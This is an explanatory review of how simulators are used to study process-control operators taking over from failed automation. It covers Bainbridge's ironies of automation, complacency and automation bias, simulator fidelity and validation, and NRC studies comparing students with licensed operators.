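# Using simulators to study human performance under automation failure in process-control tasks

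## Supervising an automated plant and why its failures are studied in simulators

Process control means keeping the physical variables of a continuously running plant, such as pressure, temperature, level and flow, within limits. In power stations, refineries and chemical plants, automatic controllers do most of this work. People in a control room monitor the controllers and intervene when needed, which is called supervisory control. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how well operators intervene when the automation fails, and what affects their performance. Serious failures in real plants are too rare and too dangerous to experiment with, so researchers stage failures in simulated plants. Some simulators are simplified plants that run on ordinary computers, and students can learn to operate them in hours. Others reproduce a whole nuclear control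 room for licensed crews.

Anyone who wants to use the results needs to know what the experiments show about people who must take over from failed automation. They also need to know where else the findings hold, since pilots, ships' officers and doctors also supervise automatic systems or act on automated advice.

### An ordinary shift and a failed controller

Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, followed five crews from one nuclear plant for 40 hours, including 16 hours of simulator training. Each crew had a shift supervisor, a foreman, one operator for the reactor, one for the secondary circuit (the steam side of the plant) and an unlicensed fifth member for the auxiliary panels. In routine work the foreman reads the steps of a written procedure aloud and the operators carry them out. Much of their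 remaining effort goes into finding out the plant's state. At one shift change the incoming crew asked about a boiler they would soon need and learned only that it was under test. Two hours later they were still unsure of its status. The boiler was in fact available, but the panel operator, who knew of a scaffold near it, decided to start the spare. The previous shift had not tested the spare, and it failed to start.

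Carvalho and his co-authors observed crews during shutdown, testing, startup and training, which are busy periods. Operators have much less to do by hand during steady running. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* examined that condition in a field study of 27 operators at two power plants over more than 200 hours. Besides watching dials, the operators found ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, make important information stand out and create information that the designers had not planned for. Other industries have similar routines. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* reports that energy network operators monitor the network, carry out planned maintenance and try to anticipate unexpected events.

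A simple fault shows how an operator's job changes when the automation can no longer control the process. Suppose a controller keeps a tank half full by reading the level and adjusting the inlet valve, and for weeks the operator has no reason to touch the valve. Then an outlet pipe cracks and begins to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve wider, so the level stays at half and the display looks normal. Once the leak grows too large for the fully open valve to offset, the level drops and an alarm sounds. The operator, who had nothing to do a minute earlier, now has to work the valves by hand, steady the level, find out why it is falling and decide whether to shut the process down.

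The response to an alarm is sometimes simple. *Evaluation of a multi‐step catalytic co‐processing hydrotreatment* describes a BP refinery that suspends the process in its hydrofiners (units that treat oil with hydrogen) after an alarm and restarts it once staff have found and repaired the cause. A nuclear crew still has work to do after shutdown, because the reactor core needs cooling. In emergencies, nuclear crews follow highly prescriptive written procedures, and Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) used simulated emergencies to find out how much diagnosis the crews still had to do themselves.

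The controller in the tank example worked as its designers intended until it ran out of range. In other cases the controller stops, or a sensor gives it a false reading. Researchers differ on which of these to count as automation failures.

### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of why such takeovers go badly comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that system designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. A designer who automates everything possible also leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could think how to automate, and may have given little thought to supporting them.

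The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and to take over from it (or call someone who can). Bainbridge began with the takeover because its demands also explain why monitoring is hard.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots repeatedly. The fine parts of the skill, how far to turn the valve and when, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. In the tank example, such an operator could make the level swing, and would then have trouble telling whether the leak or their own corrections were the cause. Yet a takeover usually happens when something is wrong with the process, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

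It also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which develops only through use and feedback and is easy to retrieve only if a person uses it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The second is knowledge of the plant's present state, including the predictions and decisions operators have already made about the process. This takes time to build up, and manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately after an alarm does not have that time.

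On monitoring, Bainbridge relied on laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, according to which even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed for basic monitoring, which raises the problem of who notices when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty arises when a computer makes decisions because people make them less well. The operator cannot check those decisions in real time, and Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". Automatic controllers can also "camouflage" a fault, as in the tank, by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control.

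Her conclusion was that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument is persuasive, but much of it is reasoning supported by a handful of studies, and some parts have better evidence than others. The claim about vigilance is the most open to question. Operators in the field study at two power plants reshaped their displays to make the job more active rather than watching passively, which weakens the comparison with a laboratory vigilance task. But the study does not show that these operators would have caught a slow leak masked by a compensating controller, and 200 hours of normal running could hardly have shown it.

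### The terms the experiments use

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley grouped several of Bainbridge's concerns under the term "out of the loop". An operator who is out of the loop no longer follows what the automated process is doing and so is slow to take over. Kaber and Endsley traced four problems to this removal from direct control: missed changes in the process, too much trust in the controller, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill. They reported that these problems do more harm when the system fails than when it runs normally.

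Situation awareness is knowing the current state of a system, what that state means and what will happen next. The operator of the leaking tank might see that the inlet valve is unusually far open, understand that liquid must be escaping somewhere, and predict that the level will fall once the valve is fully open. An operator can get the first step right and fail at a later one, for example by reading the valve position correctly but not realizing that there is a leak.

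Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for. If the software has always detected leaks correctly, the operator may stop comparing the flow into the tank with the flow out. Automation bias means relying on automation instead of examining the evidence oneself, and it produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the software gave no warning, and so misses a leak. In a commission error, the operator does the wrong thing because the software was wrong, such as closing pipe A when the flow readings point to a leak in pipe B.

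Complacency and automation bias overlap, though researchers at first treated them separately. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that attention plays the central role in both. Complacency appeared in experts as well as novices when other manual tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. These findings complicate Bainbridge's case for training. Practice may well preserve an operator's ability to steady a tank by hand, but the review gives little reason to expect that it will make the operator look at the flow readings.

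Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task by hand after losing the automation that had been doing it. Steadying a leaking tank may be hard for anyone, so a poor score means little unless it is compared with the scores of people who have controlled the same tank by hand throughout.

### Four stages and the degree of automation

Researchers traditionally treated automation as a choice between having a person or a machine do a given task, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a finer scheme for deciding what to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying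 the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The stages for the leak in pipe B are as follows.

| Stage | Automation that works | Automation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors measure the flow into the tank and out through each pipe, and the display highlights these readings | A sensor sticks and the display goes on showing an old value |
| Analysing it | Software compares the flows and reports a leak in pipe B | Software reports a leak in pipe A, which is sound |
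| Selecting an action | Software recommends closing pipe B and sending the flow through pipe A | Software recommends closing pipe A |
| Carrying it out | Software closes and opens the valves | The command goes out but the valve on pipe B does not move |

Automation also varies in authority within a stage. Software that selects an action might list every option, recommend one, or act unless the operator objects. The degree of automation rises as automation covers later stages and as it gains authority at each of them. A system clearly has a higher degree of automation than another if it does everything the other does and more. It is harder to say whether a system that analyses with great authority outranks one that suggests actions with little authority. The measure matters because a higher degree of automation is claimed to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation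 fails.

Kaber and Endsley drew up their own scale, with ten levels from manual control to full automation. It assigns monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the person, the computer or both. They tried all ten levels on 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached a deadline at its centre. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the students had to work by hand for a minute. The students dealt with considerably more boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their choices than when they did everything manually. They dealt with fewer when they generated strategies jointly with the computer than when they did so alone. Performance therefore depended on which part of the task the computer took over, and more help was not always better. Kaber and Endsley expected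 the benefits to carry over to process control, but the experiment did not test this, and the box task has none of the slow, interacting physics of a refinery.

### Why accident reports cannot settle the matter

Reports on real accidents suggest many things that can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to which cause mattered. According to the National Academies, investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant attributed the operators' errors to inadequate training, a badly designed control room, questionable emergency procedures and poor means of monitoring the basic state of the plant. All of these were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from the accident how much each contributed. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects either, because better training, more simulators and redesigned control rooms also arrived together.

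Routine plant records have a different weakness. In *Notes on human performance analysis*, Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) compared sources of data on nuclear operators and pointed out that event reports cover only abnormal events. If ten operators relied too heavily on an alarm system and one of them missed a fault, the files would include that one but not the other nine, or careful operators who also missed faults. Carvalho and his co-authors cite a finding that human error was a major component in all nuclear accidents. This finding has the same weakness, because investigators cannot use a factor common to every accident on file to learn how the accidents differ from uneventful days. Reporting is also uneven. Bainbridge noted that people may report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

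Observation in the control room avoids this selection but seldom catches a failure. In the energy-network study, researchers recorded normal operation on two consecutive afternoons, and no unexpected event happened. Researchers also cannot plan detailed recording of a real failure, because they don't know in advance when to record or what. Hollnagel and his co-authors pointed out that in a simulator the experimenter knows the disturbance beforehand. The experimenter can therefore have video, eye-movement recording and physiological measurements running when it arrives, and afterwards replay the session to the operators and ask what they were thinking.

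The larger benefit of simulators is that experimenters can control the comparison. They can make pipe B leak at the same minute for every participant, give a randomly chosen half leak-detecting software, and have the software wrongly identify pipe A as the source. If the assisted group closes the wrong pipe more often than the group working from raw readings, neither the tank nor the leak can explain the difference. Researchers used this approach with whole crews in a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000). They used simulators of a conventional and an advanced plant to run five accident scenarios that a plant must be designed to withstand, with crews of the size that regulations require and with smaller ones. Plant records could not have provided that comparison because they contain no matched set of emergencies handled by crews of both sizes.

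More experimental control means less realism, and the NRC has described its more recent experiments as an attempt to balance the two. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, however realistic the simulator, and that engineers may not know how the plant would behave if a predictable fault has never occurred. An experiment can still present participants with an unfamiliar fault, because it only has to be new to them.

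## Building the simulator and checking that it is good enough

To study a controller failure, an experimenter needs a simulated plant that responds believably, automation that can fail, a way to trigger the fault, displays for the operator, and a record of what happened. Small-scale simulations and full-scope simulators both have these parts and differ mainly in how detailed each part is.

### The parts of a simulator

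The plant model calculates what the process does, and it does so with balances. The mass in a tank changes by what flows in minus what flows out. The heat in a reactor's cooling water changes by the heat the core adds minus the heat the water gives up. A digital computer advances such a model in small time steps. At each step it works out the flows from the current state, treats them as constant until the next step and updates the state. For a tank:

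new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

Rancor, a small-scale nuclear simulation, uses equations of this kind. According to Ulrich (2017), *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures*, the model conserves mass and enthalpy (the heat content of the fluid) but simplifies much of the rest. Coolant flow rises in proportion to the number of pumps running. The steam generators, which pass heat from the reactor's water to a separate steam circuit, work best when half full and only slightly worse at other levels. Earlier versions had more faithful physics, which the developers dropped as needlessly complicated. By comparison, RELAP, a code that engineers use to predict reactor behaviour for safety purposes, has hundreds of thousands of lines.

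A full-scope simulator needs code that calculates how water and steam behave in the plant. *Digital Full-Scope Mockup of a Conventional Nuclear Power Plant Control Room* (Boring, Agarwal and colleagues, 2012) describes the layers of such a simulator. RELAP does this calculation, a vendor's software platform runs the simulation, and a model on that platform represents the specific plant. Developers can connect this back end to real panels or to pictures of them on screens.

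Between the plant model and the operator comes the automation, which has several forms:

- A controller holds a variable at a target, as the level controller does in the tank.
- An interlock blocks an action until its preconditions hold. In Rancor, participants cannot connect the generator to the grid until the turbine turns at 1,800 revolutions per minute.
- A limitation holds the plant back, for example by lowering power, before a variable reaches the point where a shutdown is necessary.
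- A protection shuts down equipment or the whole reactor. Rancor stops the reactor if its vessel gets too hot.
- A program carries out a sequence of steps, such as starting a standby pump and opening its valves.

A stuck controller lets a variable drift, while a failed protection has no visible effect until it is needed. Rancor's interlocks and automatic shutdown keep participants from driving the plant into an unrecoverable state. This is convenient for the experimenter, but researchers using Rancor cannot observe the worst outcome of a bad decision.

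The displays determine which signs of a failure the operator can see. Boring and colleagues installed the training-simulator software from San Onofre, a nuclear station in California, at Idaho National Laboratory and found that its six front panels filled 114 screens. Their first version had four monitors, on which operators opened the screens as windows. They compared this to shining a flashlight around a dark control room. In a failure study on such a system, an operator might respond late because the automation had dulled their attention, or only because the right window was closed.

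From a separate station, the experimenter loads a starting state such as full power, inserts the malfunction and plays the part of workers elsewhere in the plant. The computer logs the session. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes the log from a series of experiments for the NRC. It recorded every switch and knob the operators moved and the alarm lights, lamps and meter readings that the simulation sent back. It could not record whether anyone had read a meter, and observers in the room could not be sure either, so the researchers classed some monitoring tasks as unobservable.

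### A controller that sticks

A tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, so each metre of depth holds 2,000 litres. The level is at its 2-metre target. A pump draws out 10 litres per second and the inlet valve lets in the same amount. For every 10 centimetres the level falls below target, the controller increases the inflow by 4 litres per second. An alarm sounds at 1.7 metres, and at 1.1 metres the liquid uncovers a heating coil, which then burns out.

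The experimenter freezes the controller's output. Nothing visible happens, because inflow and outflow still match. Ten minutes later the experimenter raises the pump's outflow to 14 litres per second. A working controller would open the valve further, and the level would settle at 1.9 metres with no alarm. The frozen controller leaves the inflow at 10 litres per second, so the tank loses 4 litres per second and the level falls by 2 millimetres per second.

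| Time after the pump speeds up | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | The reading is normal |
| 1 minute | 1.88 m | The level is already lower than a working controller would allow, but no alarm sounds |
| 2.5 minutes | 1.70 m | The low-level alarm sounds |
| 7.5 minutes | 1.10 m | The coil is exposed |

An operator who waits for the alarm has five minutes to switch to manual control and raise the inflow to at least 14 litres per second, while one who notices the problem after a minute has six and a half minutes.

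These times depend on how the model treats the outflow. If the liquid instead drains by gravity, again at 14 litres per second when the level is 2 metres, the outflow slows as the tank empties because the pressure at the outlet drops. The flow rate falls roughly with the square root of the depth. The alarm now sounds after just under three minutes, but the level takes about 18 minutes to reach the coil. This one-line change to the model gives the operator more than 15 minutes after the alarm instead of five, yet a participant watching the first few minutes would hardly notice the difference.

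### From desktop simulations to replica control rooms

| Simulator | What it models | Who can run it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCAMS | The life-support system of a spacecraft, with automatic control of oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity | Students, after some hours of training | Any resemblance to a particular industrial plant; crew work |
| Rancor | A simplified pressurized water reactor, from shutdown to producing electricity | Students, after about 40 minutes of training | Detailed physics; the real pace of a plant |
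| Win-NPA | A pressurized water reactor, in reduced scope, on a personal computer | People with some nuclear training | The full control room and its crew |
| Generic pressurized-water-reactor simulator at Idaho National Laboratory | A whole plant of a common Westinghouse type, but no particular station | Licensed operators | An exact match to the operators' own plant; simple experimental control |
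| HAMBO and NORS at Halden, Norway | A boiling water reactor (HAMBO) and a pressurized water reactor (NORS), each with a real Nordic plant as its model | Licensed crews | The panels that crews know from home; large samples |

AutoCAMS resembles a power station less than the others do, but it suits experiments on fault diagnosis. The experimenter can make a valve leak or stick, and a software assistant can name the fault and recommend a repair. The experimenter also controls the assistant and can make it wrong whenever the design requires. The subsystems also affect each other. For example, adding nitrogen to restore the cabin pressure lowers the proportion of oxygen in the air.

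Ulrich made processes in Rancor run faster than they would in a real plant so that each participant would produce more data in a session, and the screen shows a running total of revenue to keep participants motivated. Both choices suit a study of how people operate a plant. They are less well suited to a study of monitoring, because a participant who has something to do every few seconds is in a very different situation from an operator on a quiet night shift.

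The generic Westinghouse-type model comes from the vendor GSE Systems. It runs on a few ordinary workstations, shows pictures of conventional panels, recalculates the plant at least twice a second and includes hundreds of ready-made malfunctions. Experimenters can also redraw its displays. But it is too complex for beginners. When NRC researchers adapted the same product for university students, they simplified two control panels, cutting the busier one to 113 instruments and controls to match the other, and gave the instruments simpler names. After pilot tests they also replaced the live physics with scripted readings, because the researchers had too little control over what each student saw when the plant reacted to that student's actions.

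Halden's laboratory, HAMMLAB, has been running since 1983. Boring and colleagues say that its simulators are functionally linked to specific plants but that its control room differs from the ones in those plants. The room is fully digital, with large overview displays and scrolling lists of alarms instead of the lit tiles on older panels. Researchers there can redesign the interface, introduce several faults at once and record eye movements. But it can be hard to tell whether a crew was slow because of the failure or because of an unfamiliar display.

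In a plant training simulator, the crew works at an exact copy of its own panels, but the researcher cannot rearrange them and has to fit around the training schedule. In a 1992 survey, simulators at single-reactor sites were already in use for an average of 2,000 hours a year. Equipment such as eye trackers is also hard to add without getting in the crew's way.

### Which kinds of fidelity a failure study needs

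Fidelity can be physical, functional or psychological. For the tank, physical fidelity means that the level gauge looks like the real one and is in the same place. Functional fidelity means that the level falls at the right rate and that opening the valve by hand brings it back up. Psychological fidelity means that the operator has to do the same kind of thinking as in the plant, which involves noticing the drop among other readings, working out that the controller has stuck, and deciding what to do. It also means that the operator has the same reasons for trusting the controller beforehand.

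A simulator for studying automation failure needs functional fidelity in every part of the plant that the fault affects. In the tank example, a wrong assumption about one flow changes how long the operator has to respond, so a result such as "most participants recovered in time" may only reflect that assumption. The model of the rest of the plant can be much cruder. A researcher who simulates a failure of the tank's controller does not need an accurate model of the turbine, unless operators would look at the turbine for clues.

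Scripted panels lack functional fidelity because opening the valve does not change the level. Researchers can use them to test whether students notice a changing gauge, but not whether students can take over from a failed controller.

Physical fidelity matters less for most failure studies. Boring and colleagues cite evidence that simulators with similar functions give comparable results, but they add that Halden has been unable to validate all its findings as fully as its researchers might like, for lack of comparable plant-specific research simulators. Appearance becomes important when finding the instrument is part of what is being studied, for example when the experimenter is measuring how quickly crews locate the one reading that contradicts a faulty display.

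Psychological fidelity matters most and is the hardest to check. A researcher can compare a simulated pressure with a measured one, but there is no reference recording of how an operator thinks during a real failure. Realistic panels don't guarantee psychological fidelity, because even in a perfect replica a licensed crew knows that it is in a simulator meant for practising emergencies.

### Comparing the simulator with plant data

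Validation against plant data tests functional fidelity. For nuclear simulators in the United States, the reference standard is ANSI/ANS-3.5, first published in 1979. The current edition is ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018). ANSI approved it in October 2019, and the American Nuclear Society lists it as reaffirmed in September 2024. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), issued for comment in April, would endorse this edition as an acceptable way to meet the agency's rules on simulators for training and licensing.

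NRC staff have described the basic procedure, which is to set criteria, collect data, compare the two and act on any deviation. The details are clearest for the 2009 edition, which *A Statistical Method for Benchmarking Nuclear Reactor Plant Models* (McCloskey and Smith, 2016) summarizes. In steady operation, the main temperatures, pressures and power readings must match the plant to within 1% of the instrument's range. Most of the main flows, the water level in the steam generators and electrical output must match to within 2%, and everything else to within 10%. For malfunctions and other changes, the paper quotes a requirement that any observable change go in the same direction as in the real plant or the best available estimate.

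Both versions of the tank would pass these two checks, because each holds steady at exactly 2 metres and the level falls in each when the controller sticks. Yet the operator has five minutes after the alarm in one version and more than 15 in the other. The standard also includes tests of whole training scenarios and comparisons with real events, which could catch such an error. But a researcher who plans to report response times should compare the rate of change directly with plant data for the specific fault in the experiment.

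McCloskey and Smith offer one way to do that. Their program compares two curves and gives each variable scores between 0 and 1 for how often the model stays within tolerance, how far its average is off, how much the size of the error varies and whether the curves rise and fall together. They tested a version of RELAP against measurements from a large pipe break experiment at a test facility. Reactor pressure scored 0.94 overall, but the speed of the main coolant pumps scored only 0.59 and the density of the water in one pipe 0.49. They use 0.7 as a warning level for this kind of accident rather than a pass mark, partly because noisy measurements can lower the score of a good prediction. Scores vary widely within a single simulation, so a good result for the plant as a whole doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for the variable the operator will be watching.

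Plant data are also missing for many faults that researchers want to use. Performance testing, as defined in the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), an early draft of the same guide, can compare the simulator with "actual or predicted" plant behaviour. For a fault that has never happened, the prediction comes from another model. The 2018 edition of the standard also no longer has a fixed list of malfunctions, because many of the old entries did not apply to new reactor designs. According to the American Nuclear Society (2019), simulator owners should instead choose malfunctions by analysing what their operators need to learn. A simulator can therefore fully meet the standard even if nobody has tested the fault an experimenter wants to use.

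### Operators in simulators and in plant records

Operators can behave differently in a simulator than in a real plant, even when the plant model is accurate. The NRC funded an early attempt to measure that difference. Designers needed to know how quickly operators respond so they could decide which safety actions to leave to them and which to automate. Real emergencies had produced few usable response times, so the NRC's contractors timed crews in training simulators and collected plant records to calibrate the results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* describes the measure they used, which was the time operators took to make their first correct manual action in response to an abnormal event.

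Krois and Haas report that the simulator data came from 24 crews on boiling water reactors and 34 on pressurized water reactors. Experienced boiling-water operators responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plant records, and their times varied less. Relatively inexperienced pressurized-water operators seemed to take at least as long in the simulator as in the field. In a later analysis, which used records from the plant that the simulator copied, the two sets of times were more alike. Krois and Haas called the findings suggestive and "certainly not conclusive".

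Part of the uncertainty came from the plant records. Operators often wrote their logs some time after the event and rounded times to the nearest minute, which matters a great deal for an action that takes 20 seconds. Plants also kept different kinds of data, and some event reports had misleading titles. The simulator sessions added uncertainty too, because the crews were in the middle of a training course and could expect an emergency at any moment.

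Average response times do not show how often operators respond too late. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) found that the 95th-percentile time, which only one response in 20 exceeds, was on average five times the median. With that ratio, if the median response to the alarm on the pumped tank were one minute, one operator in 20 would take more than five minutes and burn out the coil. If people in a real plant were six times slower, the median would be six minutes and more than half would respond too late.

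Beare and colleagues also separated sudden events from events that develop slowly. In the field, operators took much longer to respond to the slow ones, and their response times varied more. This difference did not appear in the simulator. They thought the simulator sessions had not reproduced the wide variety of circumstances in which real events occur.

The field data and the simulator data disagreed about whether slow events are harder to catch. For research on automation failure, this disagreement matters more than the overall gap in speed, because a comparison between two groups would still be sound if simulators made everyone faster by the same factor. A controller that masks a leak produces a slow event, so experiments may underestimate how long such a fault goes unnoticed when nobody is expecting one.

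## Choosing and training the participants

Participants can be students, formerly licensed operators, or currently licensed crews. Students are much easier to recruit, but the experimenter has to teach them everything they need to know, and some research questions can't be studied with people who have only just learned how the plant works.

### How many people an experimenter can recruit

Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, recruited 156 students through a university's online participant pool and trained each in about two hours. They also recruited 18 experienced people by advertising inside the NRC, which employs former plant and navy operators. Other nuclear studies have used fewer participants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Thermal Dispatch Operator Study* (2024) tested a display for plants that divert some of their heat away from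 the turbine. Two formerly licensed operators worked through 15 scenarios, some with simulated faults. *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator* describes a 2019 study at Halden on small modular reactors, which also had two former operators.

Working crews are the hardest participants to recruit. The NRC considered running its experiments at a utility or at its own training centre but ruled out both because training already filled the simulators and licensed operators had little time to spare.

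The number of participants limits how small a difference an experiment can reliably detect. Suppose response times to an alarm have a standard deviation of one minute. If a researcher splits 152 students into two equal groups, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 27 seconds between them, at the usual 5% significance level. With 18 operators, the difference would have to be about 85 seconds for the same chance of detection. A test with two operators can show that a display confuses an experienced person, but it can't show how often this happens.

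### Why a novice may fail at a takeover

Suppose a student has watched the automatic level controller for an hour when it freezes and the pump speeds up. The student turns the valve the wrong way, and the heating coil burns out. The automation may have put the student out of the loop, or the student may never have known how to steady a tank.

Return-to-manual performance is usually compared with that of a group who control the tank by hand throughout. If both groups have had the same training, this comparison can separate these explanations, because the manual group do not lose an automatic controller and have to deal only with the faster pump. The invented results below show why the comparison matters.

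| Participants who save the coil | By hand throughout | With automation until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Operators | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Twelve of the 20 students with automation burned out the coil, but so did 11 of the students who worked by hand. Among operators, failures rose from one to six when they had automation. The students' results don't show that harm because the task was too hard for them even without automation. An experimenter would need 40 operators to fill the lower row, more than twice as many as the NRC found. The practical alternative is a small-scale simulation of a plant simple enough for students to master.

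The manual group gets an extra hour of practice while the others watch, which confounds the comparison. A third group can help by using the automation for most of the hour but taking over by hand ten minutes before the pump speeds up. If this group does as well as the manual group, the main problem for the people who took over at the moment of failure was losing track of the tank. If it does as badly as those people, lack of practice is the likelier cause.

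### The Human Performance Test Facility

The NRC started its Human Performance Test Facility programme in 2012 to find out whether students could stand in for reactor operators. It planned to use students to find error-prone tasks and sensitive measures, then repeat the work with operators. The first three experiments, which Hughes and colleagues report as two studies, had 152 students, not counting four who failed the training, and 18 former operators. The students used either a desktop computer or a wall of touchscreens.

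All participants worked through a simulated loss of alternating-current power. They did three kinds of task, with four steps of each:

- Checking: finding an instrument and confirming that it was in the state the procedure called for.
- Detection: watching a gauge for five minutes and acknowledging each of its 60 changes, then doing the same with another gauge.
- Response implementation: finding a valve and opening or shutting it.

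Hughes and colleagues did not have participants assess the plant's condition or plan a response, because novices lack the knowledge to do so. They simplified the panels and labels, aiming to place demands on students similar to those a full panel places on operators.

After each kind of task, participants rated their workload from 0 to 100 on six scales, including mental demand and frustration. They also gave a quick rating halfway through. Sensors recorded brain activity, heart rate, and the flow and oxygen content of blood in the brain, and the computer logged errors.

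| | Students | Former operators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 152 | 18 |
| Panels | Two, simplified, on a desktop or touchscreens | Three, at full complexity, on touchscreens |
| Training | Two hours, with a pass mark | Two hours, with no pass mark |
| Workload in detection | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| Workload in checking | 34.3 | 23.7 |
| Workload in response implementation | 34.0 | 25.0 |

Both groups found detection the most demanding, and the oxygen measurements were consistent with this. The operators rated the other two tasks about ten points easier than the students did, partly because of the equipment. Students' ratings averaged 40.5 on the desktop and 30.9 on touchscreens, though they were less accurate on the touchscreens. The operators, who all used touchscreens, averaged 28.8. The gap between the operators' two seats was much larger, with averages of 19.6 in the first and 37.9 in the second.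 Hughes and colleagues thought this was probably because two of the four valves in the second seat showed the opposite of what the instruction called for. With nine people in each seat, a detail like that can affect the ratings more than whether the participants are students or professionals.

Heart-rate variability also changed with the task in students but not in operators. Students rated checking highest on the quick scale, while the operators' quick ratings did not differ between tasks. The operators gave their ratings aloud within earshot of each other, and Hughes and colleagues suspected that the operators did not want to admit to being busy.

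Hughes and colleagues describe the operators as making relatively few errors, and the operators usually found the right control at the first attempt. But they acknowledged only 48% of the gauge changes in one seat and 33% in the other. Habit may explain some of this, because some operators waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its reporting limit to make sure that the reading had settled. That is good practice in a plant, but it would count as slowness in an experiment that measures response time.

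Experience with other reactors could also make the simulator harder to learn. A red light means an open valve in commercial plants and a closed one in the military. Operators who came from boiling water reactors or the navy had the most trouble learning the scenario, and made errors with colours and switch directions. The best performers were student employees who had played a crew member in 30 sessions. The one former operator whose own plant was the model for the simulator did equally well. Experimenters who recruit former operators therefore have to give them time to unlearn old control-room habits, which may otherwise look like effects of automation.

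For the fourth experiment, the NRC put formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator with conventional panels and on a digital simulator of part of a plant. A former operator on the research team acted as the senior operator, so that each session ran much like the earlier ones even though the simulated plant now responded to participants' actions. The NRC's *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations* (2025) reanalysed some of the data from all four experiments. Both students and operators rated their workload lower than the physiological measures implied and needed repeated attempts at some actions.

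Lin et al. (2022), in *Novices as models of expert operators*, concluded from three of the experiments that students can stand in for operators in studies of workload, and left automation to future research. Their conclusion is fair for comparing how demanding different tasks or displays are. It does not extend to takeovers, because none of these participants took over from failed automation, and doing so depends on the assessment and planning that the students did not have to do.

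### Students and operators on Rancor

At the test facility, students used simple panels and operators used full ones, so both the participants and the equipment differed. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University compared professional operators with students on the same simulator, Rancor. They wanted data for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make particular errors. Such data usually come from licensed operators in full-scope simulators.

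*Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared students and operators on two simulators, Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator. This design can show whether a gap between the two groups widens on the more complex Compact Nuclear Simulator. If it does, researchers cannot apply one correction factor to all student data. Researchers have since found that amply trained students have about the same mental workload as operators on simplified control-room tasks, though they may not understand the reasons for their actions as well. On Rancor, as in the test facility, equal workload is weak evidence that students would cope as well as operators with an unfamiliar fault.

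### One operator or a whole crew

Nuclear operators work in crews, but crews are hard to compare in experiments because two crews can reach the same safe result in different ways. Hughes and colleagues simulated a crew but studied one student at a time. An experimenter played the senior operator and read out the instructions. A trained actor played the second operator, whom the student believed to be another participant. The student had to repeat each instruction and wait for confirmation, as in a real control room, but no other crew member's decisions could affect the results.

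The drawback is that the actor never catches anything the student misses. Suppose two operators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a stuck controller. Both will overlook it only 9% of the time if they check independently, but perhaps close to 30% of the time if they rely on the same misleading display. Only an experiment with real crews can show which figure is closer to the truth.

When real crews take part, 18 people do not count as 18 separate results, because members of a crew influence each other. When a researcher compares crews, a standard correction is:

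effective number = people ÷ (1 + (crew size − 1) × correlation)

The correlation within crews measures how alike members of the same crew are, from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, 18 operators in pairs provide as much information as 12 independent people, and 18 in crews of three provide as much as nine. If the measure belongs to the whole crew, such as the time until it shuts down the reactor, 18 operators in crews of three give only six results.

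### Training to a set standard

Training to a criterion means that participants start the experiment only after they reach a set score. Hughes and colleagues taught students in three phases: communicating in the crew's formal style, finding and operating instruments, and following the emergency procedure. Students had two attempts to score at least 80% in each phase. Average scores were above 95%.

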